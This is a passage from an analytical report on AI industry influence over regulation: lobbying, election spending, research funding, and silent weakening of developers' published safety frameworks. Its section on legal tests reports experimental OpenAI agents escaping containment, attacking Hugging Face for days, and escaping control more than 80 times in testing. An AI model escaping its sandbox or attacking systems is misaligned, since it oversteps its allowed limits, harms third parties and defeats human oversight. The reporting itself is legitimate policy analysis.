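*Agenda-setting* can begin before there is a bill. Companies tell officials that regulation would let China win an AI race, or run workshops on which risks deserve attention. They also steer the debate towards engineering details, where they know more than anyone else. One former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Voluntary promises can also set the agenda. Some experts worried that Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House commitments would become the template for regulation,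 in which case a first step towards binding rules might also limit how far those rules go. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

*Advocacy* includes private meetings, panels and dinners. Elected officials find these hard to refuse because turning a lobbyist away looks like a snub. Trade associations help by presenting a position as the industry's consensus, although their largest members may have had the most say in it.

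*Academic capture* can happen without anyone changing their mind, because a company can fund researchers who already agree with it. Universities also depend on companies for the computing power they need to study large models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example of how hard such ties can be to see. Seventeen researchers had published an article arguing that far-reaching AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Five had ties to companies that the article did not disclose, and one was a vice-president at Meta. A note added later stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

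Casper and colleagues note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They accept that many people who want evidence-based AI policy have motives other than delay, and undisclosed ties don't make an argument wrong. But demanding more evidence can be self-defeating if companies hold that evidence and can limit what they release, a practice called *information management*. For example, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when other developers still tended to release such details.

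The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list may prompt them to mention what is on it. Most experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

### What news reports can add

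Experts' impressions need checking against what companies have done in public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles for signs of capture. They drew 25 at random from a set they had collected themselves. For the other 75, they searched online for articles from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They narrowed the 24,629 results to 181 relevant Reuters articles and took their sample from those.

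They sorted what they found into 27 mechanisms, from bribery and lobbying to sponsoring research. They counted 249 instances and found at least one in 89 of the 100 articles. The most common category was influence on public debate and knowledge, such as exaggerating what a product can do or playing down its risks. The second was "elusion of law", or breaking laws such as those on privacy and copyright, or interpreting them contentiously. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

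This doesn't mean that 89% of news about AI policy describes capture. A company can exaggerate its product or infringe copyright without changing any regulation, so many of these instances would fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The coding also took a lot of judgement. Two people coded each article separately, and in 35 articles they identified no mechanism in common until they discussed their disagreements.

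The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. The Reuters figure probably understates how common lobbying is, because quiet meetings, unlike lawsuits, don't make news. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The researchers also said in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The study is most useful as a list of tactics to look for.

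### Who brings evidence to regulators

Only one of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study raised information overload, the central problem in Wagner's theory. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in 2,664 public comments to American federal agencies. Companies, universities, campaigners and others wrote the comments in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

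Businesses cited less than other organisations. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities about 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They also think the result is at odds with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

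But this doesn't rule out the problem Wagner described, which was sheer volume. Comparing comments of equal length removes the advantage of a company that can afford to write more. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, such as reports, which can take up much of an official's time. A company can describe its own systems at length without citing anything. Businesses may also leave some of the work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did.

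Some commenters cited material from their own organisation, and 38 of them, or 5% of all commenters, made 55% of these citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities. Officials who want to avoid one-sided evidence should therefore check who produced it, whether or not a business submitted it.

Giving an agency evidence doesn't always change its rule. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. However, other research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

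### Staff who change sides and the European code of practice

Companies can also hire the people who used to write the rules. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of this "revolving door" in the articles they analyzed, of which six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten cases, officials owned part of a company while they were in office.

One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This suggests that Microsoft had good access, but not that it changed the law. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to matter more once AI laws were in force, because an agency's interpretation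 of a single line could then decide whether a company succeeded or failed.

Companies sometimes pay for technical staff in government as well. One expert said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. Industry money may have softened these offices' views, or their staff may have learned which proposals wouldn't work.

In Europe, companies helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues, relying on a commentary by critics of the code, say that it got weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. Even if the critics are right, that doesn't prove that companies caused the change. To show that, researchers would need to match companies' requests with changes between drafts, then find out why the drafters agreed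 to them. The drafters might have thought, for example, that the Act gave them no power to demand more. The complaint is also about human rights, so it doesn't show that the code's protection against catastrophic risks got weaker.

### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures Wei and colleagues cite from the campaign group Public Citizen. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. These figures show who has access to officials, but they don't distinguish companies that want stricter rules from those that want none.

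Election spending is easier to interpret, because AI money went to two rival networks in the 2026 American midterms. Both used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (NOTUS, 2026). It opposes policies that it thinks "stifle innovation" and wants national AI rules instead of separate state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

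Public First, which wants tighter regulation, started a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

It's hard to tell how much money was involved. Leading the Future said by April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed showed $75.8 million across the network's three super PACs. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose funding is less public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, the network routed more than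 $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of this went on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written an AI regulation bill in the New York State Assembly and was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. In June, Fortune (2026) gave a higher total of $27 million for the race, with $19 million from committees that supported Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take cues from either company and for whom no AI company had spent heavily. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the committees supporting Bores had spent more than twice as much, so money alone can't explain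 the result.

Both networks still had excellent records in the primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. All of Public First's candidates except Bores had won. But a committee can build such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this pattern for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

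The AI committees mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash. The committees' biggest general-election bet then lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which was partly funded by the AI industry, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of who funded them.

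The elections also did not test what voters thought of AI regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in March that advertisements funded by AI and cryptocurrency committees in Illinois only occasionally referred to those industries and focused on other subjects, such as opposing President Trump.

The money could still influence policy without winning elections. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. That decision would not appear in spending records and would be hard to prove in any other way. But lawmakers fear a committee less when it loses its most expensive races.

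### Blocking rules or asking for them

AI money funds both sides of the debate over regulation, so critics can accuse developers of capture whether they oppose rules or ask for them. The accusation that developers block rules fits the fears of most experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, as well as Leading the Future's stated aims. But a government may leave AI unregulated because it honestly expects the rules to do more harm than good. Some of the politicians and researchers who oppose strict rules have no obvious financial interest in the outcome.

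The opposite accusation is that developers ask for safety rules because the rules would burden their rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central regulator would be vulnerable to such pressure even if nobody involved were corrupt. Leading developers could influence its decisions, and professions that AI threatens to displace, such as lawyers, could use it to protect their jobs.

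David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described Amodei's proposal for compulsory checks and a government power to block risky training as regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Earlier, in September 2026, after developers had called for government help to slow AI development, Sacks questioned why they needed anyone's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). He thought product liability should keep developers in line without an approval system, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

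The worry is reasonable, because rich companies can more easily afford audits and compulsory waiting periods, and companies have a reason to influence an official who can block a rival's training run. Developers can answer that they face a collective-action problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one. Sacks is right that no company needs permission to slow down, but neither permission nor liability removes the competitive pressure, at least in the case of liability for a catastrophe that the company wouldn't survive.

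Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits on advanced AI, which makes it less likely that Amodei's plan is meant to hurt those rivals. But these companies are all established and could all benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

Wei and colleagues found limited support for the idea that developers were seeking barriers to entry. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy against competitors, and in two of them the experts were doubtful. One said that developers had not yet built businesses worth protecting, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now. The other pointed out that training runs costing a billion dollars would keep newcomers out regardless of the rules. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. A company that wanted strict rules to hurt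 its rivals would presumably ask for them in private too, so this behaviour looks more like obstruction.

Those who allege capture can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues questioned whether some companies' complaints about capture were sincere. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped fund Leading the Future. A self-interested critic can still be right, just as a developer can profit from a rule that protects the public.

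Asking what a rule would do is therefore more useful than asking why somebody wants it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes having Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage a rule gives large developers by exempting companies whose models pose little danger and having independent testers set the tests. If the large developers still supported the rule after those changes, the charge that they wanted it to burden rivals would be weaker.

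### Testing one case: Mistral and the EU AI Act

The case of the French developer Mistral is a good test of what it takes to prove capture. Cédric O was a senior French official responsible for digital policy and was known as a critic of the technology industry. After leaving government, he co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would exempt the company from regulatory requirements. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up the case independently.

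The evidence of intent is strong by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because O had a stake in the company and sought a specific exemption for it.

The evidence of a harmful change is weaker. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models but made them lighter for many open-source ones, whose weights anyone can download. Critics would have to show that this concession harmed the public. Open models help outsiders study AI and compete with the largest developers, but they also make safeguards easier to remove.

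It is also unclear whether O's lobbying caused France's position. France had its own reasons to protect a promising national company and might have taken the same position without the lobbying. Experts told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists in Europe appeal to this kind of national interest. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know what French negotiators wanted before O approached the government, and to have messages or testimony showing that the lobbying changed their position. Without that evidence, the case shows an attempt at capture but doesn't prove that it succeeded.

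## Measuring whether developers keep their published safety rules

Influence over governments matters less if developers already follow strict rules of their own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most risk management was still voluntary. Outsiders can read these frameworks, score them and compare successive versions, but it is much harder to find out whether a company's staff follow its framework.

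### Why rules and practice come apart

*Decoupling* is the sociological term for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then shield their everyday work from those structures. Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) added that an organisation facing conflicting demands may satisfy some with talk and others with action. For example, an AI developer might publish a safety framework to reassure governments, then let its product managers set release dates without consulting the framework.

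Diane Vaughan found a less cynical explanation when she studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called it *structural secrecy*. Specialists in a large organisation see only their own part of the work, so nobody may notice how far the whole has drifted. At an AI developer, one team might shorten a test and another relax an access rule, each for good reasons, without anyone considering the combined effect.

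*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) pointed out that the two explanations predict different patterns in how companies describe changes to their own rules. Under structural secrecy, the people who write the summary leave out changes they failed to notice, whether those changes make the company look better or worse. Under decoupling, they should leave out more of the changes that make the company look worse.

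### Evidence for the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the 2023 promises against what companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which joined in 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence of meeting it.

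The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies earned no points for it.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises was to report publicly, so a company could keep the others without telling anyone. Companies have the strongest case for silence on security, because a detailed description of how they guard their weights could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. High scores are also ambiguous, since a company might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising anything. Wang and colleagues suggested that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what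 they did to meet each promise.

Companies seem to be publishing less than they did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year, close to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

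Part of this fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers introduced new indicators, added Chinese companies and had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. A harder test affects rankings less than scores, but the rankings also changed a great deal. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Most companies still published the results of safety tests, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

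### What the frameworks promise

It helps to know how much a company's safety framework promises before checking whether the company keeps it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

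Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, so low scores are unsurprising. The scores are more revealing when compared with 54%, which a company could reach just by copying the best provision that any of the twelve had already written for each criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where copying would give a score of 75% and the median was 20%. Eight of the twelve frameworks named no executive in charge of risk, seven did not mention internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

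Vague wording makes compliance hard to test. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps that promise whatever it does. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, so an outsider would struggle to tell when the company had accepted too much.

Some frameworks also make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warned that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry. The clauses would permit the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described without any company breaking a rule.

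These scores measure documents, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's ranking is justified.

### How companies report changes to their frameworks

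A score goes out of date when the company revises its framework. Stelling and colleagues, for example, scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. They also noticed that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Zhu set out to measure how often developers do this, using 43 framework versions from twelve developers and whatever the developers had published about their revisions.

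Seven of the twelve had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions. A commitment was any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covered;
- what triggered it;
- who was involved;
- how firmly it bound the company;
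- what the company would disclose;
- what would follow from a given result.

Changing "will" to "may" counted, as did dropping an item from a list introduced by "including". Rewording a rule without changing its strength didn't count, nor did dropping an item from a list introduced by "for example".

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

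| Category | What the company's account tells a reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed and in which direction | Meta stated that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| Partly announced | Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" when it moved from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve |
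| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI reduced a promise of access for outside researchers and governments to an optional clause on outside testing |

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent and the lenient version doesn't:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes

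lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0 contained 86 material changes. The company announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 58/86, or 0.67, under the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 27/86, or 0.31, under the lenient measure, which excludes them.

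In an account of about 14,000 words, Anthropic did explain at length why it had loosened its commitment to pause, which was the main change in the revision. But it didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The silent revision rate counts both changes equally, although the change to the pause commitment mattered far more.

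The eight revisions that companies explained in some form contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. These figures exclude xAI because it published no account of any of its four revisions. The rates depend on how finely one divides a framework. If the test is only whether the company mentioned some change in each section, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

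Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, mostly to fix typos and similar minor errors. Meta's replacement in early 2025 was more serious because it narrowed the scope of the company's framework, which no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

### Mostly weaker, and less clearly announced

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure probably overstates the trend. Zhu coded any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, and without those the share is 70%. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as an improvement, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes. But a new promise to publish a report may not compensate for the loss of a promise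 to stop training, so neither figure shows whether protection fell.

Under the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. They were silent about a larger share of weakenings than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu thought this fit decoupling better than structural secrecy, which gives no reason for companies to be quieter about weakenings. Zhu did not claim that anyone meant to deceive, since the people who write these accounts may simply be proud of the new measures.

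The evidence for decoupling is weaker than those percentages suggest. Under the lenient reading, companies said nothing at all about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be chance. They were more likely to mention the subject without making the change clear when the change was a weakening. The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings, and the significance test treats changes within one revision as independent, although the same people probably wrote them up together.

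The study's biggest weakness is that no person other than Zhu checked the coding. Zhu wrote the coding rules, made the final decisions and used language models for the independent checks. The models were all versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the developers in the study. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the companies had announced. For announced changes, two of the models scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

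Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Earlier, decisions about whether a change was partly announced or silent had a large effect. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate dropped from 53% to about 30%, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote. No equivalent figure exists for other industries, so it's hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

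A company that weakens its published safety rules has not necessarily become less careful. It could keep running a test that it no longer promises to run, but outsiders would have no promise to hold it to if it stopped.

### Missing reports

Some companies have plainly failed to publish what they promised. Stelling and colleagues listed six that had committed to publishing a safety framework after the Seoul summit but had not done so, including Mistral and Zhipu. They also described how xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that usually reports a model's abilities and test results, despite a commitment to share such results. xAI's draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August 2025.

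California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework in May and promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first in preview and then in full, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of these releases. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the company had broken the law at least three times.

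OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the basis for how it managed serious risks, and that the new document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. It had tested the models under the older framework and given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability.

A company with one document for regulators and another for its own decisions looks like a textbook case of decoupling. But if OpenAI did the same assessments under a different name, the public lost little except clarity. That defence looks weak for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of that risk, and OpenAI had disclosed only in July that its models had escaped from a test.

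### The first legal tests

By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU's AI Office appeared to have published a finding that a developer had broken SB 53 or the European code of practice. In California, this may reflect how the state looks for breaches more than how well developers behave. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint against OpenAI did come from an outside watchdog.

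California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its conduct rather than missing paperwork. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The lawsuit's caption instead cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

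The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If the state can prove this, the case will be better evidence of a gap between rules and practice than any score given to a document, because it will compare the rules with what staff did. The reason for the gap might still be unclear. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in earlier weeks that its agents had escaped. Ignoring them would suggest decoupling, while missing them would fit structural secrecy.

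The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The company allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, according to the complaint. If an official with subpoena powers has this much trouble getting information, researchers who rely on published documents are likely to miss a great deal.

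*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It called the law a critical first step, but said California needed to build up independent assessment and make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

### Explaining a change and listing it

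SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, and the EU code requires them to explain how and why a framework changed. Zhu argued that a company can meet both requirements without telling readers which commitments it altered.

Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting its update cadence "to align with regulatory obligations". That justification may be a good one, but it doesn't tell readers that the maximum interval between discussions had doubled from six months to twelve. A list of changes would give both intervals and mark the change as a weakening. Readers need such a list to see where protection may have fallen, and they need the justification to help them judge whether the company had a good reason or put something equally strong in its place.

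There is no sign yet that SB 53's duty to justify changes has made them easier to find. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they give no reason to expect that justifications alone will solve the problem.

Zhu therefore proposed requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A *redline*, or marked-up copy showing every edit, would provide most of this automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that its redline marked all five material changes, while the summaries published with it did not properly identify two of them. However, a redline doesn't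 show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment, so a developer could hide an important change among dozens of trivial ones.

Checking a list of changes also requires the old text. Anthropic keeps a changelog for a separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't verify the changes it lists. Regulators could solve this by keeping a public archive of past versions. The EU's AI Office already receives each update from the companies that signed the code, so it could calculate a silent revision rate for each company under existing law.

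A duty to list changes could lead companies to write vaguer commitments so that they don't have to report weakening them. A promise to do whatever seems "appropriate", for example, never needs revising. Rewarding companies only for low silent revision rates would encourage this, so regulators would also need to score how much each framework promises, as Stelling and colleagues did.

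## Case histories of developers: a dropped pause commitment and a joint call to slow down

Anthropic's loosening of its commitment to pause was one of 86 material changes in Zhu's count of silent revisions, but it is the clearest case of a developer citing competition as its reason for weakening a safety promise. Nine months later, after rival chief executives had publicly backed a slowdown, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model. The theory of racing predicts the weaker promise much better than the delay.

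### The original promise and its escape clause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, it was the first safety framework from any developer, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for it were ready.

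A footnote allowed an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a reckless one, had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but many people thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

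Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it began to allow six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around its safeguards. The same versions added protections, including a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Each change had a plausible reason, so it would have been hard to tell at the time whether the policy was eroding or improving.

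### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 was much larger.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No general promise; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Current (ASL-3) safeguards, such as filters against weapons requests | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
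| Security against theft of model weights by states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic promises specific work on security, monitoring and testing |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Left out |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
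| Future plans | Outline safeguards for two levels ahead | Outline them for one level ahead, and publish a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective-action problem as the main reason for dropping the pause commitment. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Like the developers in the race model, Anthropic acted on what it expected its competitors to do.

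Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had a dangerous capability, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the move away from implied promises to pause was its biggest change. He defended the move partly on practical grounds, saying that the ASL-3 safeguards had taken a great deal of work and that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security against state-backed thieves. He also didn't expect governments to pass strong enough rules.

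Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and disclose more. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

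Williams and Freund still had serious doubts. A report that calls a risk unacceptable while defending the model's release will not alarm governments as much as a pause would. Other companies may also retreat from their commitments without publishing similar reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It has to get an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model capable enough to double the pace of AI research. Williams and Freund suggested firmer promises that wouldn't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before the release of very capable models.

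Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and openly explained its main reason for dropping the pause commitment. It can use its new reports to warn people about a dangerous model, but they wouldn't stop the company from building one, as a pause would. This is erosion because protection against future models fell, and the reports only partly make up for the loss.

### Promises that depend on competitors

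In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, it would delay its own until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It also promised to delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless or secretive.

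OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their safeguards depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI's 2025 framework sets conditions. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, it promises to announce the change publicly, check that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

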